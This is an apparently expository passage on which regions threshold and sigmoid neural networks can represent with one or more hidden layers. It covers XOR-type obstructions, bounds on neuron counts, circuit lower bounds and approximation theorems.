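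The simplest configuration is the XOR-situation, in which the accepted side of an essential line changes along the line. Suppose we reflect triangle B in the line y = 0, so that its corners are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (2, −1). The accepted points then lie above the line along the bottom of A and below it along the top of the reflected triangle. At each of these two places, we choose one point just above the line and one just below it, away from the crossings with other boundaries. If the two points are close enough to the line, a neuron with any other boundary gives the same output at both. A neuron with the boundary y = 0 fires at both upper points or at both lower points, and each of these pairs contains one accepted and one rejected point. Every neuron therefore fires at equally many accepted and rejected points, so the two classes balance, and one hidden layer cannot produce A together with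 the reflected triangle.

An XOR-bow-tie occurs at a point P where essential lines cross. Two cells that touch P are opposite if they lie on different sides of every essential line through P. The region has a bow-tie at P if it includes both cells of one opposite pair and neither cell of another. The quadrants have one at the origin, but they also have an XOR-situation on each axis. With four lines, a bow-tie can occur without an XOR-situation. An example is the union of two right-angled wedges that meet at the origin, one covering the directions from 0° to 90° and the other from 135° to 225°. Each of the four lines forms part of the boundary on only one side of the origin, so its accepted side cannot change. The region still has a bow-tie at the origin, because it includes the opposite directions 20° and 200° and excludes 100° and 280°. The argument for the quadrants applies to points in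 these four directions, shifted slightly if they lie on a neuron's boundary.

An XOR-at-infinity is like a bow-tie at an infinitely distant point. It has four unbounded cells, two accepted and two rejected, and each essential line either has all four on the same side or separates the two accepted cells from each other and the two rejected cells from each other. For example, pulling the bow-tie's two accepted quadrants apart gives the region where x and y are both greater than 1 or both less than −1. The accepted side doesn't change along any line, and no three lines meet. But take p and −p in the accepted parts, and q and −q in the rejected quadrants between them. If the points are far enough out and no neuron's boundary is parallel to the direction of p or q, every neuron again fires at exactly one point of each pair.

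Brightwell and colleagues add the critical cycle, which involves several crossing points and is built from critical pairs. Two cells of the same class that touch a crossing point P form a critical pair for an essential line H through P if they are on the same side of H but on different sides of every other essential line through P. Close to P, a neuron whose boundary misses P gives the same output on both cells, and one whose boundary passes through P along any line other than H fires on exactly one of them. The pair behaves like an opposite pair, except that a neuron with boundary H fires on both cells or on neither.

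An accepted critical pair and a rejected one at the same point P balance for every neuron except those on H₁ and H₂, the lines for which the pairs are critical. At a second crossing point on H₁, another accepted pair and rejected pair can cancel the imbalance on H₁, but may leave one on a further line. If a chain of such pairs returns to H₂ and cancels the last imbalance, the cells balance for every possible neuron, so one hidden layer cannot produce the region. The illustrated example has three crossing points, with six accepted and six rejected cells. Brightwell and colleagues state that further lines can complete the example so that it contains none of the other three obstructions. A region can therefore have no obstruction around any single point or at infinity and still be impossible for one hidden layer to produce.

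### What Farkas' lemma proves near a crossing

Each of the four configurations rules out an exact network with one hidden layer. Showing that such a network exists when they are all absent is harder, but Brightwell and colleagues did so near a single crossing point in the plane, where the bow-tie is the only obstacle.

Suppose k essential lines meet at P and divide its surroundings into 2k wedges, numbered in order around P, so that wedge i is opposite wedge i + k. The network has one hidden neuron for each line, oriented so that neuron i fires on wedges i to i + k − 1. With three lines, for example, neuron 1 fires on wedges 1, 2 and 3, and neuron 2 fires on wedges 2, 3 and 4. The output neuron needs weights w₁, …, wₖ and a threshold θ such that the weights of the firing neurons add up to more than θ on accepted wedges and less than θ on rejected ones. This gives one linear inequality for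 each wedge, or 2k inequalities in k + 1 unknowns.

Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, states that such a system either has a solution or contains a contradiction that we can expose by multiplying the inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up. Here, the multipliers amount to a weight for each wedge. If the system has no solution, there are wedge weights, not all zero, with two properties:

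- For each neuron, the accepted wedges on which it fires have the same total weight as the rejected wedges on which it fires.
- All the accepted wedges together have the same total weight as all the rejected ones.

Neurons i and i + 1 fire on the same wedges, except that neuron i + 1 loses wedge i and gains the opposite wedge, i + k. If wedge i is accepted and has positive weight, losing it lowers the accepted total, and wedge i + k must restore exactly that amount to keep the balance. Wedge i + k must therefore be accepted and have the same weight, because a rejected wedge would raise the rejected total and increase the difference. The same reasoning applies to rejected wedges. It also applies to the step after neuron k, because the wedges outside neuron 1's half-plane balance too.

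Every wedge with positive weight therefore has an opposite wedge of the same class. The accepted and rejected totals are equal and nonzero, so at least one opposite pair is accepted and at least one is rejected, which forms a bow-tie. So if there is no bow-tie at P, the inequalities have a solution, and the k essential lines alone can produce the pattern near P.

From far enough away, non-parallel lines look as if they all cross at one point, so the same proof applies to the unbounded cells. Parallel lines require a long case analysis. Brightwell and colleagues conclude that outside the convex hull of the crossing points (the smallest convex set that contains them all), one hidden layer can produce the pattern exactly when there is no XOR-at-infinity.

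### Gibson's theorem and the use of extra lines

In 1996 Gavin Gibson proved a positive result that is not limited to the surroundings of one point. In Brightwell and colleagues' restatement, one hidden layer can produce a polyhedral region in the plane if three conditions hold:

1. The inputs come from a closed and bounded part of the plane, such as a large disc.
2. The region has no XOR-situation.
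3. No three essential lines meet at a point.

The theorem shows that a small change can make some of the impossible cases possible. Triangle A and the reflected copy of B are impossible together because they share the line y = 0. If we lower the reflected triangle by 0.01, the shared line becomes two parallel lines, and all the conditions hold for inputs in any large disc.

Gibson's nonconstructive proof shows that suitable weights exist but not how to find them. It also relies on extra lines, which belong to hidden neurons but contain no part of the region's boundary. An extra line splits cells and gives the pieces different codes, so accepted and rejected codes that balanced before may no longer balance. This can remove the need for a second hidden layer.

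An example is the region made up of two squares, one with 1 < x ≤ 3 and 1 < y ≤ 3 and the other with −3 ≤ x < −1 and −3 ≤ y < −1. Their sides lie on eight horizontal or vertical lines, so each neuron on these lines tests either x or y alone. The points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are in the region, and (2, −2) and (−2, 2) are not. Both pairs have the same x-coordinates and the same y-coordinates, so each neuron fires equally often on the two pairs, and no output weights can separate one pair from the other.

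Two diagonal lines solve the problem. Let the output neuron add 1 for each of these six conditions that holds:

x > 1, y > 1, x < −1, y < −1, x + y > 2, x + y < −2.

Let it also subtract 4 for each of the conditions x > 3, y > 3, x < −3 and y < −3, and fire if the result is greater than 2.5. Inside the larger square, where both coordinates are between −3 and 3, the results are:

| Position | Coordinate conditions that hold | Diagonal conditions that hold | Result |
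|---|---|---|---|
| In one of the two squares | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One coordinate above 1, the other below −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only one coordinate outside the range −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Both coordinates from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the larger square, at most three of the first six conditions hold and the network subtracts at least 4, so the result is negative. The network accepts exactly the two squares, using one layer of ten hidden neurons. The diagonals are not part of the boundary, because crossing them away from the squares never moves the result past 2.5.

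Brightwell and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Michel Cosnard, Pascal Koiran and Hélène Paugam-Moisy for an example of this effect. Because of it, we cannot always decide whether one hidden layer is enough by checking the codes of the region's own cells. If the codes are separable, one layer is enough, but if they are not, extra lines may still help. Mayoraz reports a proof, found with Motakuri Ramana, that nested regions never need extra lines, so the two squares are not a nested region. There can also be many extra lines. Mayoraz mentions simple regions for which every known network with one hidden layer has exponentially many neurons relative to the length of the region's description.

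### Is the list of obstructions complete?

Brightwell and colleagues conjecture that, in the plane, one hidden layer can produce a polyhedral region, up to errors of zero area, exactly when the region has no XOR-situation, XOR-bow-tie, XOR-at-infinity or critical cycle. They proved that one hidden layer cannot produce a region that has any of these. Gibson's theorem covers the converse for bounded inputs when no three essential lines meet at a point. The difficult cases involve multiple crossings or unbounded regions, where solutions for the separate parts may not fit together into one network. There appears to be no published proof or counterexample.

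Even a complete list might not provide a fast test. Mayoraz proved that it is NP-hard to decide, from a description of a region as a union of intersections of half-spaces, whether one hidden layer can produce the region. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The problem remains NP-hard if the network may use only the half-spaces in the description. Much of the difficulty comes from the description itself, since in many dimensions it is already hard to tell whether such a union leaves any point uncovered. In the plane, the problem is easy if the network may use only the lines in the description, because there are few enough cells to list and linear programming can test whether their codes are separable. The possibility of extra lines makes the planar question hard to settle.

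There are further obstructions in three or more dimensions. Brightwell and colleagues mention an example by Gibson in which two planes are each consistent, meaning that the accepted side never changes, but the line where they cross is not. One region with this property consists of the points with z > 1 and x > 0, together with the points with z < −1 and y > 0. The accepted side of the plane x = 0 is always x > 0, and that of y = 0 is always y > 0. The planes z = 1 and z = −1 are consistent too.

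To see why one hidden layer fails, take four points close to the vertical line x = y = 0, where ε is a small positive number:

| Point | In the region? |
|---|---|
| (ε, −ε, 2) | yes |
| (−ε, ε, 2) | no |
| (−ε, ε, −2) | yes |
| (ε, −ε, −2) | no |

The output of a neuron whose boundary contains the vertical line does not depend on height, so it is the same at the first and fourth points, and at the second and third. Any other neuron gives the same output at both upper points and at both lower points if ε is small enough. (If its boundary crosses the vertical line at height 2 or −2, we choose slightly different heights.) Either way, the neuron fires on as many accepted points as rejected ones. The obstruction lies along a line, whose dimension is between those of a boundary plane and a single crossing point. As the number of dimensions grows, such conflicts can arise in subspaces of every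 intermediate dimension, and Brightwell and colleagues found it difficult even to formulate a conjecture.

Hassell Sweatman, Gibson and Mulgrew (1998), in *Exact classification with two-layer neural nets in n dimensions*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for one hidden layer to produce a region in n dimensions when some errors are allowed, provided almost all the misclassified points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary's faces of dimension n − 3 or less. In three dimensions these faces are the corners, so a region that meets the conditions has networks that misclassify only points in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of its corners, apart from a set of zero volume. In four dimensions the errors may also lie along the edges. They offer only a conjecture for networks that are correct almost everywhere, including near these faces.

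## How many neurons does a region need?

A network for a polyhedral region can be built by giving each half-space and each polyhedron in a description of the region its own neuron. The number of neurons then depends on the description, and every region has many descriptions. Khalife and colleagues use the simplest way of dividing the space to bound the number of hidden neurons in networks that output a weighted sum.

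### Bounds from the number of pieces

The polyhedra that define a piecewise constant function, together with all their faces, form a polyhedral complex. If the smallest complex for a function has N members, 3N hidden neurons are enough. The second layer has at most N neurons, one for each member. The first layer has at most 2N, because there are at most N flat sides, with at most two neurons for each, one that fires on each side of it.

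For the unit square, the complex must also divide the outside. A convex outer piece can share only one side with the square, so there are at least four outer pieces. Extending the diagonals outwards from the corners produces exactly four. The complex then has 17 members: five pieces, eight edges and four corners. The bound is 51 neurons, but five are enough, because four can each detect points beyond one side and a fifth can fire when none of those four does.

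For some functions, the bound is much closer to the number of neurons needed. Khalife and colleagues describe a family that needs at least N neurons, in which m parallel slabs fill the space and the function has a different value on each. Their published proof doesn't count the m − 1 hyperplanes between the slabs, so it establishes only about half the claimed number. Giving the function a new, distinct value on each hyperplane repairs the proof. A single neuron cannot distinguish the points before, on and after a hyperplane, so each hyperplane then needs two first-layer neurons. With at least one neuron in the second layer, the total is at least 2(m − 1) + 1 = 2m − 1, the number of slabs and hyperplanes together.

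If errors on the boundaries don't matter, only the full-dimensional pieces count. Among p pieces there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and two pieces share at most one flat side, so the first layer needs at most that many neurons for the boundaries. The construction adds one neuron that always fires, which helps to reverse half-spaces, and p second-layer neurons, one for each piece. The total is

p(p + 1)/2 + 1,

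or 16 for the square's five pieces. This bound is the same in every dimension. To get the boundaries right too, Khalife and colleagues need up to 3(ep/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ neurons in n dimensions, where e ≈ 2.718, because edges, corners and other faces can greatly outnumber the pieces.

### A region with many pieces and few neurons

The number of pieces in a region can be a very poor guide to the number of neurons it needs. One example is the region of d-dimensional space where an even number of coordinates are negative. The coordinate hyperplanes cut the space into 2ᵈ orthants, the higher-dimensional version of quadrants, and the region consists of half of them. Of any two orthants that share a side, only one is in the region, so no pieces can merge.

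Kong and colleagues nevertheless produce this region with two hidden layers of d neurons each. Let hᵢ fire when xᵢ > 0, and let gₖ fire when at least k of the neurons h₁, …, h_d fire. The network outputs

(−1)ᵈ (1 − 2g₁ + 2g₂ − 2g₃ + … + 2(−1)ᵈ g_d).

If exactly j coordinates are positive, only g₁ to gⱼ fire. The bracket is 1 when j is even and −1 when j is odd, so the output is (−1)ᵈ⁻ʲ. Away from the boundaries, d − j is the number of negative coordinates, and the output is 1 on the region and −1 elsewhere.

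With ten coordinates, the region has 512 orthants. A separate AND neuron for each would bring the total to 522 hidden neurons, and the formula for p = 1,024 pieces allows 524,801. The network above uses only 20 because each gₖ fires on many orthants at once and the output weights cancel the unwanted ones. Khalife and colleagues constructed the same function with three hidden layers. One hidden layer is not enough, because for d = 2 the region is the pair of opposite quadrants.

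### What later layers cannot add

The first layer of that network cannot be smaller. Each of the d coordinate hyperplanes contains part of the region's boundary, and a network of any depth needs a separate first-layer neuron for each such hyperplane.

The number of neurons in the first layer also limits how well a network can approximate a region or function. With p first-layer neurons, the output has at most p + 1 constant pieces along any straight line, whatever the network's depth.

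Kong and colleagues use this to bound the error for any continuous function on a cube. If the function's values range from 0 to 1, it takes every value in between along the segment from a lowest point to a highest one, but the network takes at most p + 1 values there. If the worst error is ε, each network value can approximate only function values within ε of it, a range of length at most 2ε. These ranges must cover the interval from 0 to 1, so 2ε(p + 1) ≥ 1. With 100 first-layer neurons, the worst error is therefore at least 1/202, no matter how many layers follow. A narrow later layer can raise this bound. If the last hidden layer has a single neuron, the network has only two possible outputs, so the worst error is at least 1/4.

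### Approximating a disc

A line crosses the edge of a disc only twice, so counting pieces along lines gives no useful bound for a disc. The number of first-layer neurons still controls the accuracy. One hidden layer of N neurons can produce a regular N-sided polygon inscribed in the disc, which covers a share (N/2π) sin(2π/N) of its area:

| Sides | Share of the disc missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36% |
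| 10 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.0007% |

For large N the missed share is about 6.6/N², so using ten times as many neurons makes the error a hundred times smaller. Moving the sides slightly outwards, so that each one cuts through the circle, reduces the total error to about 2.5/N².

More layers can improve this by at most a constant factor. Suppose a network with N first-layer neurons classifies a disc of radius 1. Along a ray from the centre, its output can change within a small distance δ of the circle only if one of the neurons' N lines crosses the ray there. Because the circle curves, each line stays within δ of it over an angle of at most about 4√δ. If δ = 0.6/N², the N lines together cover less than half of all directions. In every other direction, the output is the same just inside and just outside the circle, so the network is wrong over a distance of at least δ. A network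 of any depth therefore misclassifies an area equal to at least about 0.6/N² of the disc's area.

### Inputs made of zeros and ones

When the inputs are zeros and ones, only the labels at the corners of a cube matter, so the first layer no longer has to match a particular boundary. In this case, a network with a second hidden layer can need far fewer neurons than a network with only one.

The standard example is the inner product mod 2. It takes two strings of n bits, x and y, and is 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. A network with two hidden layers can compute it in almost the same way as the parity of signs. The first layer has one neuron for each position i, which computes the AND of xᵢ and yᵢ. The second has n neurons g₁, …, gₙ, where gₖ fires when at least k neurons in the first layer fire. The output neuron fires when g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − … > 1/2. The network has 2n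 hidden neurons, and all its weights are 1 or −1.

With one hidden layer, the same function needs exponentially many neurons if the weights in either layer are small, meaning whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of n. This is a real restriction, because some threshold neurons with n binary inputs need weights that grow faster than 2ⁿ. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this result and the strongest lower bounds known for other threshold networks as of November 2026. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they are:

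| Network | Lower bound for some explicit function |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, small weights in either layer | exponential in n |
| One hidden layer, any weights | size n^2.5 |
| Two hidden layers, small weights at the output | n^1.5 neurons |
| Any depth, any weights | a constant times n neurons |

A function is "explicit" if a definite rule or algorithm defines it. Without this condition the problem would be easy, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits and far fewer small networks. Most functions therefore need exponentially many neurons at any depth, but it is hard to prove this for a particular function.

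### How the lower bounds work

When the output weights are small, the exponential bound extends the balance argument that ruled out one hidden layer for opposite quadrants, where every possible hidden neuron fired equally often on chosen accepted and rejected points. Suppose the output weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to V. The output neuron's sum is at least 1 higher on every accepted input than on any rejected one, so its average over the accepted inputs is also at least 1 higher. The hidden neurons produce this difference, so the fraction of inputs on which a neuron fires must differ between the two classes by at least 1/V for at least one of them. This is the discriminator lemma of András Hajnal and colleagues. For the inner product mod 2, these fractions differ by only an exponentially small amount for every threshold neuron, so V must be exponentially large. If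 each weight is small, the number of neurons must also be exponentially large.

When the output weights are unrestricted, the lemma gives no useful bound. For one hidden layer with arbitrary weights in both layers, the best known lower bound on size is n^2.5, which Lijie Chen, Avishay Tal and Yichuan Wang published in 2026, improving on an earlier bound of nearly n².

For two hidden layers, Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved the n^1.5 bound in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015). They also showed that such networks need about n^2.5 connections. Their function, a generalised form of Andreev's function, has two groups of inputs, and the first group selects which function to apply to the second. The proof of the neuron bound assumes that a smaller network exists and derives a contradiction:

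1. Fix most of the second group's bits at random. Many first-layer neurons become constant, because the bits still free can no longer change the sign of their sums.
2. Apply the discriminator lemma to the output neuron. Some second-layer neuron must then agree with the target function noticeably more often than chance.
3. That neuron and the few remaining first-layer neurons form a small network with one hidden layer. There are too few different networks of this kind to match every function that the first group can select, so for some choice of those bits none of them does better than chance by a noticeable amount.

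A decade later, n^1.5 is still the best lower bound proved for two hidden layers. Nobody has proved one that grows faster than every power of n, even for networks whose weights are all small.

The known bounds become weaker as depth increases. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* also covers parity, which is 1 when an odd number of its n inputs are 1. With small weights, parity takes about n neurons in one hidden layer but only about √n in two. *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017) shows that, with any weights, parity needs n^(1+c) connections at each fixed depth, for some positive c that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Known constructions come close to this, so parity cannot yield a much stronger bound.

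Lower bounds on size are hard to prove even for networks of simpler gates if their depth is unlimited. In *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, Wu and Wang (2026) study circuits made mostly of two-input gates, with a limited number of larger gates, such as majority votes, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. They prove that, for infinitely many m, computing a certain function of m bits takes at least a constant times m√(log m) gates. The factor √(log m) is only about 4.5 for a million inputs.

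### Why stronger bounds are hard to prove

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, note that for threshold networks with binary inputs, an extra layer has been proved to help only in going from one hidden layer to two. An obstacle that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified in the 1990s helps to explain why. Many lower-bound proofs are "natural", meaning that they find a property that no function with a small network has, that a sizeable share of all functions have, and that a computer can test quickly from the full table of a function's values.

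Such a test could also break certain cryptographic systems. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed pseudorandom functions that small threshold networks of constant depth can compute. These functions are meant to be indistinguishable from random ones, but a natural property would fail for all of them and hold for many random functions, so it would tell the two apart. If these functions are secure, no natural proof can give strong lower bounds for all constant-depth threshold networks.

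Krishnan and Mossel avoid the obstacle by studying networks that output exact real numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output their sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. They give a function of n bits that a ReLU network of constant width and n + 1 layers computes exactly. A network with d layers of width w can do so only if wᵈ is at least a constant times 2ⁿ. The result depends on unlimited precision, because threshold networks of constant depth and moderate size can compute the function to a limited number of binary digits.

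### The cost of combining two cheap functions

One hidden layer can't always produce the union or the intersection of two regions that it can produce separately. With binary inputs, it can produce any combination, but it may need exponentially many neurons.

In *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, Bun and Juvekar (2026) prove this for the AND of two copies of a simple function F. F takes two vectors a and b, each with d whole-number coordinates written in binary, and outputs 1 when a·b ≤ 0. Each coordinate has about d digits, so the number n of input bits is about d². Multiplying out the digits turns a·b into a weighted sum of products, each of which is the AND of one bit of a and one bit of b. One hidden layer of about d³ AND neurons, with large output weights, can therefore compute F.

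Now consider the function that is 1 when F is 1 for both of two independent pairs of vectors. Bun and Juvekar show that a network with one hidden layer and small first-layer weights needs 2^(Ω(√n)) neurons to compute it, meaning at least 2^(c√n) for some constant c > 0 when n is large. Complexity theorists call such a network a threshold of majorities. A network with two hidden layers does not need this many. Its first hidden layer computes the digit products for both pairs, its second has one neuron for each copy of F, and its output neuron takes the AND.

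The proof uses sign rank, a geometric measure of a function whose input is split into two vectors, a and b. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which each a can be represented by a point, and each b by a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, so that the point lies in the half-space exactly when the function is 1. F has sign rank at most d + 1. By an earlier theorem, a network with one hidden layer of s neurons and first-layer weights at most W can only compute functions with sign rank at most a constant times nsW. The inner product mod 2 has exponential sign rank, so it needs exponentially many neurons when W is small. This proves the other half of its lower bound.

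Bun and Juvekar prove that the AND of two copies has exponential sign rank. They first replace the whole-number vectors with points on a sphere. Averaging any arrangement of points and half-spaces over all rotations then gives a smooth function of two numbers, s₁ = a₁·b₁ and s₂ = a₂·b₂. This function must have one sign when both numbers are negative and the other sign in the remaining three quadrants. Near the origin, a smooth function is almost a polynomial, and no polynomial has this sign pattern. A polynomial's lowest-degree terms decide its sign very close to the origin. If that degree is even, these terms have equal values at opposite points, but the both-negative and both-positive quadrants need different signs. If it is odd, they have opposite values at opposite points, but the two mixed quadrants need the same sign.

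The averaged function avoids this contradiction only if it is extremely close to zero around the origin, where almost all pairs of random points on a high-dimensional sphere fall. The points in the arrangement must then lie, on average, extremely close to the boundaries of the half-spaces, which requires a very large number of dimensions by a theorem of Jürgen Forster. A further argument is needed to carry the result back to whole-number vectors, because rounding points on the sphere may change the sign of their products.

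OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model found the first proofs of an exponential gap, with n^(1/4) in the exponent, after Bun and Juvekar asked it how to improve a much smaller known gap. They then worked with the model to simplify the argument and raise the exponent to √n. The result doesn't extend to arbitrary first-layer weights, for which the best known lower bound is n^2.5.

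## What can sigmoid neurons represent that threshold neurons cannot?

A single sigmoid neuron with a cut-off of 1/2 accepts the same half-space as a threshold neuron, and any other cut-off c between 0 and 1 gives the parallel half-space w·x + b > ln(c/(1 − c)). Because the sigmoid s is increasing, a cut-off on s(z) is equivalent to a cut-off on z. Replacing only the output neuron of a larger network with a sigmoid therefore doesn't change which sets the network can represent, and the differences come from the hidden neurons.

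Two hidden sigmoid neurons are enough to produce a curved boundary. Take the network that accepts (x, y) when

s(x) + s(y) > 3/2.

With threshold neurons in place of the sigmoids, it would accept the quadrant where x and y are both positive. Writing out the sigmoids and clearing the fractions turns the condition into

e^(−x) + e^(−y) + 3e^(−x−y) < 1.

The boundary passes through (ln 3, ln 3), or about (1.1, 1.1), and approaches the two axes far from the origin without reaching them, so the region is a quadrant with a rounded corner.

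### Steep sigmoids copy threshold networks

Multiplying the hidden weights and biases by λ shrinks the boundary towards the origin by the same factor. With λ = 10, the boundary passes through (0.11, 0.11), and the region is already close to the full quadrant.

In general, the output of s(λz) differs from that of a threshold neuron by exactly

1/(1 + e^(λ|z|))

whenever z is not zero. The error is about 0.0067 when λ|z| = 5 and 0.000045 when λ|z| = 10.

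The network with one hidden layer for the two triangles shows how steep the neurons must be. Its hidden neurons test x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1, x > 2 and x + y < 3, and its output neuron fires when h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅ > 4.5. At (1/3, 1/3), the centre of triangle A, the outputs are:

| Neuron | z | Threshold | Sigmoid, λ = 5 | Sigmoid, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1/3 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
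| h₂ (weight 2) | 1/3 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| h₃ | 1/3 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| h₄ | −5/3 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| h₅ | 7/3 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weighted sum | | 5 | 4.36 | 4.99 |

With λ = 5, the network rejects every point of the plane, including the centre of the triangle, because the sum never exceeds about 4.41 and the output threshold is 4.5. If the threshold were lowered to 4.2, the network would again accept two separate, rounded regions. With λ = 20, the network accepts the centre.

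The boundary is then nearly right, but the error differs from side to side. On the left side of A, away from the corners, h₁ is 1/2 and the sum is almost exactly 4.5, so the boundary hardly moves. On the bottom side, h₂ has weight 2 and the sum reaches 4.5 only when h₂ is 3/4, which moves the boundary up by (ln 3)/20, or about 0.055.

We can also bound the error everywhere at once. The output weights add up to 6, and the threshold network's sum is at least 1/2 away from 4.5. The sigmoid network therefore gives the same label as the threshold network wherever 6/(1 + e^(λ|z|)) is below 1/2 for all five neurons. With λ = 20, this covers every point more than 0.12 from all five lines. The same reasoning works layer by layer in deeper networks. Once the first layer's outputs are close enough to 0 or 1, the second layer's sums are close to their values in the threshold network, and so on to the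 output.

### No sigmoid network accepts a triangle exactly

Increasing the steepness of the sigmoids never removes the error completely. A threshold network with one hidden layer can accept exactly the points in a triangle, but a sigmoid network of any depth can only approximate that region.

The output neuron's sum, F, cannot be positive inside a triangle and nowhere else, because F is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series gives its values near every point. If it were, F would be zero along each side by continuity. An analytic function of one variable that is zero on a short interval is zero everywhere, so F would be zero along the whole line containing the side. Close to this line, F would behave like a fixed power of the signed distance from it, multiplied by a function that is zero only at isolated points of the line. The power would have to be odd, because F would change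 sign across the side of the triangle. But then F would also change sign across the rest of the line, so it would be positive at some points beyond the corners, outside the triangle.

If a sigmoid network's boundary contains a straight piece, it must therefore contain the entire line through that piece. This rules out triangles, squares and all other polygons, but not half-planes, strips, or pairs of opposite quadrants.

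### Opposite quadrants with four neurons

No threshold network with one hidden layer accepts exactly the two quadrants where xy > 0, but four hidden sigmoid neurons are enough. The network accepts (x, y) when

s(x + y − 1) + s(−x − y − 1) − s(x − y − 1) − s(y − x − 1) > 0.

To check this, let g(t) = s(t − 1) + s(−t − 1). The condition is then g(x + y) > g(x − y). Replacing t with −t only swaps the two terms of g, so g is even. Its derivative is s′(t − 1) − s′(t + 1), because s′ is also even. s′ is largest at zero and falls with distance from it. For positive t, t − 1 is closer to zero than t + 1, so the derivative is positive and g(t) increases with |t|. The network therefore accepts a point exactly when |x + y| > |x − y|. Squaring both sides and subtracting leaves 4xy > 0.

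The sum is about 0.24 at (1, 1), −0.24 at (1, −1), and exactly 0 on the axes. Close to the origin it has the right sign but is very small, for example 0.000036 at (0.01, 0.01).

The biases of −1 are essential. The impossibility proof for threshold neurons compares a neuron's total output on an accepted pair p and −p with its total on a rejected pair q and −q. A sigmoid neuron with no bias also has equal totals on the two pairs, because s(z) + s(−z) = 1 for every z. With a bias of −1, its total on p and −p is g(w·p), which depends on how far p lies from the line w·x = 0, so the two totals can differ. A threshold neuron with the same bias outputs 0 at all four points if they are close enough to the origin, so its totals are still equal.

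The formula accepts exactly the two quadrants at every steepness λ, even though threshold neurons fail to do so. As λ grows, the sum keeps its sign but shrinks. At (0.25, 0.25), it is 0.022 with λ = 1 and 0.000045 with λ = 20. In the limit, the sum at this point is zero, and the resulting threshold network accepts only the points with |x + y| > 1 and |x − y| ≤ 1.

### What the curvature provides

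The sigmoid's advantage here comes from its curvature. Near a point t,

s(t + u) = s(t) + s′(t)u + s″(t)u²/2 + smaller terms.

Adding s(t + u) and s(t − u) cancels the linear term and leaves a multiple of u². With t = −1, this sum is the function g, so g(u) is close to g(0) + s″(−1)u² for small u, where s″(−1) is about 0.0909. Two sigmoid neurons can therefore approximate a square as accurately as we like if we scale down their input enough.

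Four neurons can then approximate a disc of radius 1. For a small number h, the network accepts (x, y) when

g(hx) + g(hy) < 2g(0) + s″(−1)h².

Dividing by the common factor turns this, approximately, into x² + y² < 1. The next term of the series shows that the network misclassifies an area equal to about 0.085h² of the disc, or 0.00085% when h = 0.01. A threshold network of any depth needs more than 260 first-layer neurons to match that accuracy, because with N such neurons its error is at least about 0.6/N² of the disc. The sigmoid network needs only four hidden neurons for any desired accuracy, but it requires high precision, because the cut-off is very close to the smallest value of the sum (only 0.000009 above it when h = 0.01).

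Multiplication takes four neurons as well. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* uses the combination

s(t + u + v) − s(t + u) − s(t + v) + s(t),

which is close to s″(t)uv when u and v are small. The method works for any smooth activation function (the function that turns a neuron's sum into its output) at a point where its second derivative is not zero. The step function and the ReLU have no such point, since their graphs consist of straight pieces.

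### Both kinds of neuron can approximate anything

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and a weighted-sum output can approximate any continuous function on a cube to within any chosen error at every point. The same year, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar universal approximation theorem for every non-decreasing activation function that rises from 0 to 1. Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues note in *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) that Norbert Wiener had essentially proved a version for functions on the real line long before.

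Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If the weighted sums failed to approximate some continuous function, a standard theorem of functional analysis would give a nonzero signed measure on the cube (a distribution of positive and negative mass) against which every neuron's output integrates to zero. Making the neurons steeper would then show that every half-space has total mass zero, which is true only of the zero measure. Kirisits and colleagues call an activation function discriminatory if no nonzero measure makes all its neurons integrate to zero, and state the theorem for all continuous discriminatory functions. Polynomials are not discriminatory, because a sum of neurons with a polynomial activation of degree k is always a polynomial of degree at most k and so cannot approximate every continuous function.

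The theorem also applies to regions. A function that is 1 inside a region and 0 outside jumps at the boundary, but we can replace the jump with a continuous slope across a thin strip. If a network approximates the continuous function with an error below 1/2, thresholding its output at 1/2 gives the right label everywhere outside the strip.

None of this separates sigmoid neurons from threshold neurons, which are universal approximators too, even with one hidden layer. The opposite quadrants show how. Let G(t) be the number of levels among 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 that lie below |t|. Two threshold neurons can test each level, one for t and one for −t, so a network with 4m hidden neurons can fire when

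G(x + y) − G(x − y) > 1/2.

This network never accepts a point with xy ≤ 0, because |x + y| is then at most |x − y|. It wrongly rejects a point with xy > 0 only if no level separates |x + y| from |x − y|. In the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, these errors form small triangles along the axes. With N = 4m hidden neurons, they cover 1/N of the square, or 1% for 100 neurons. With m = 1, the network is the limit of the sigmoid network above and misclassifies a quarter of the square.

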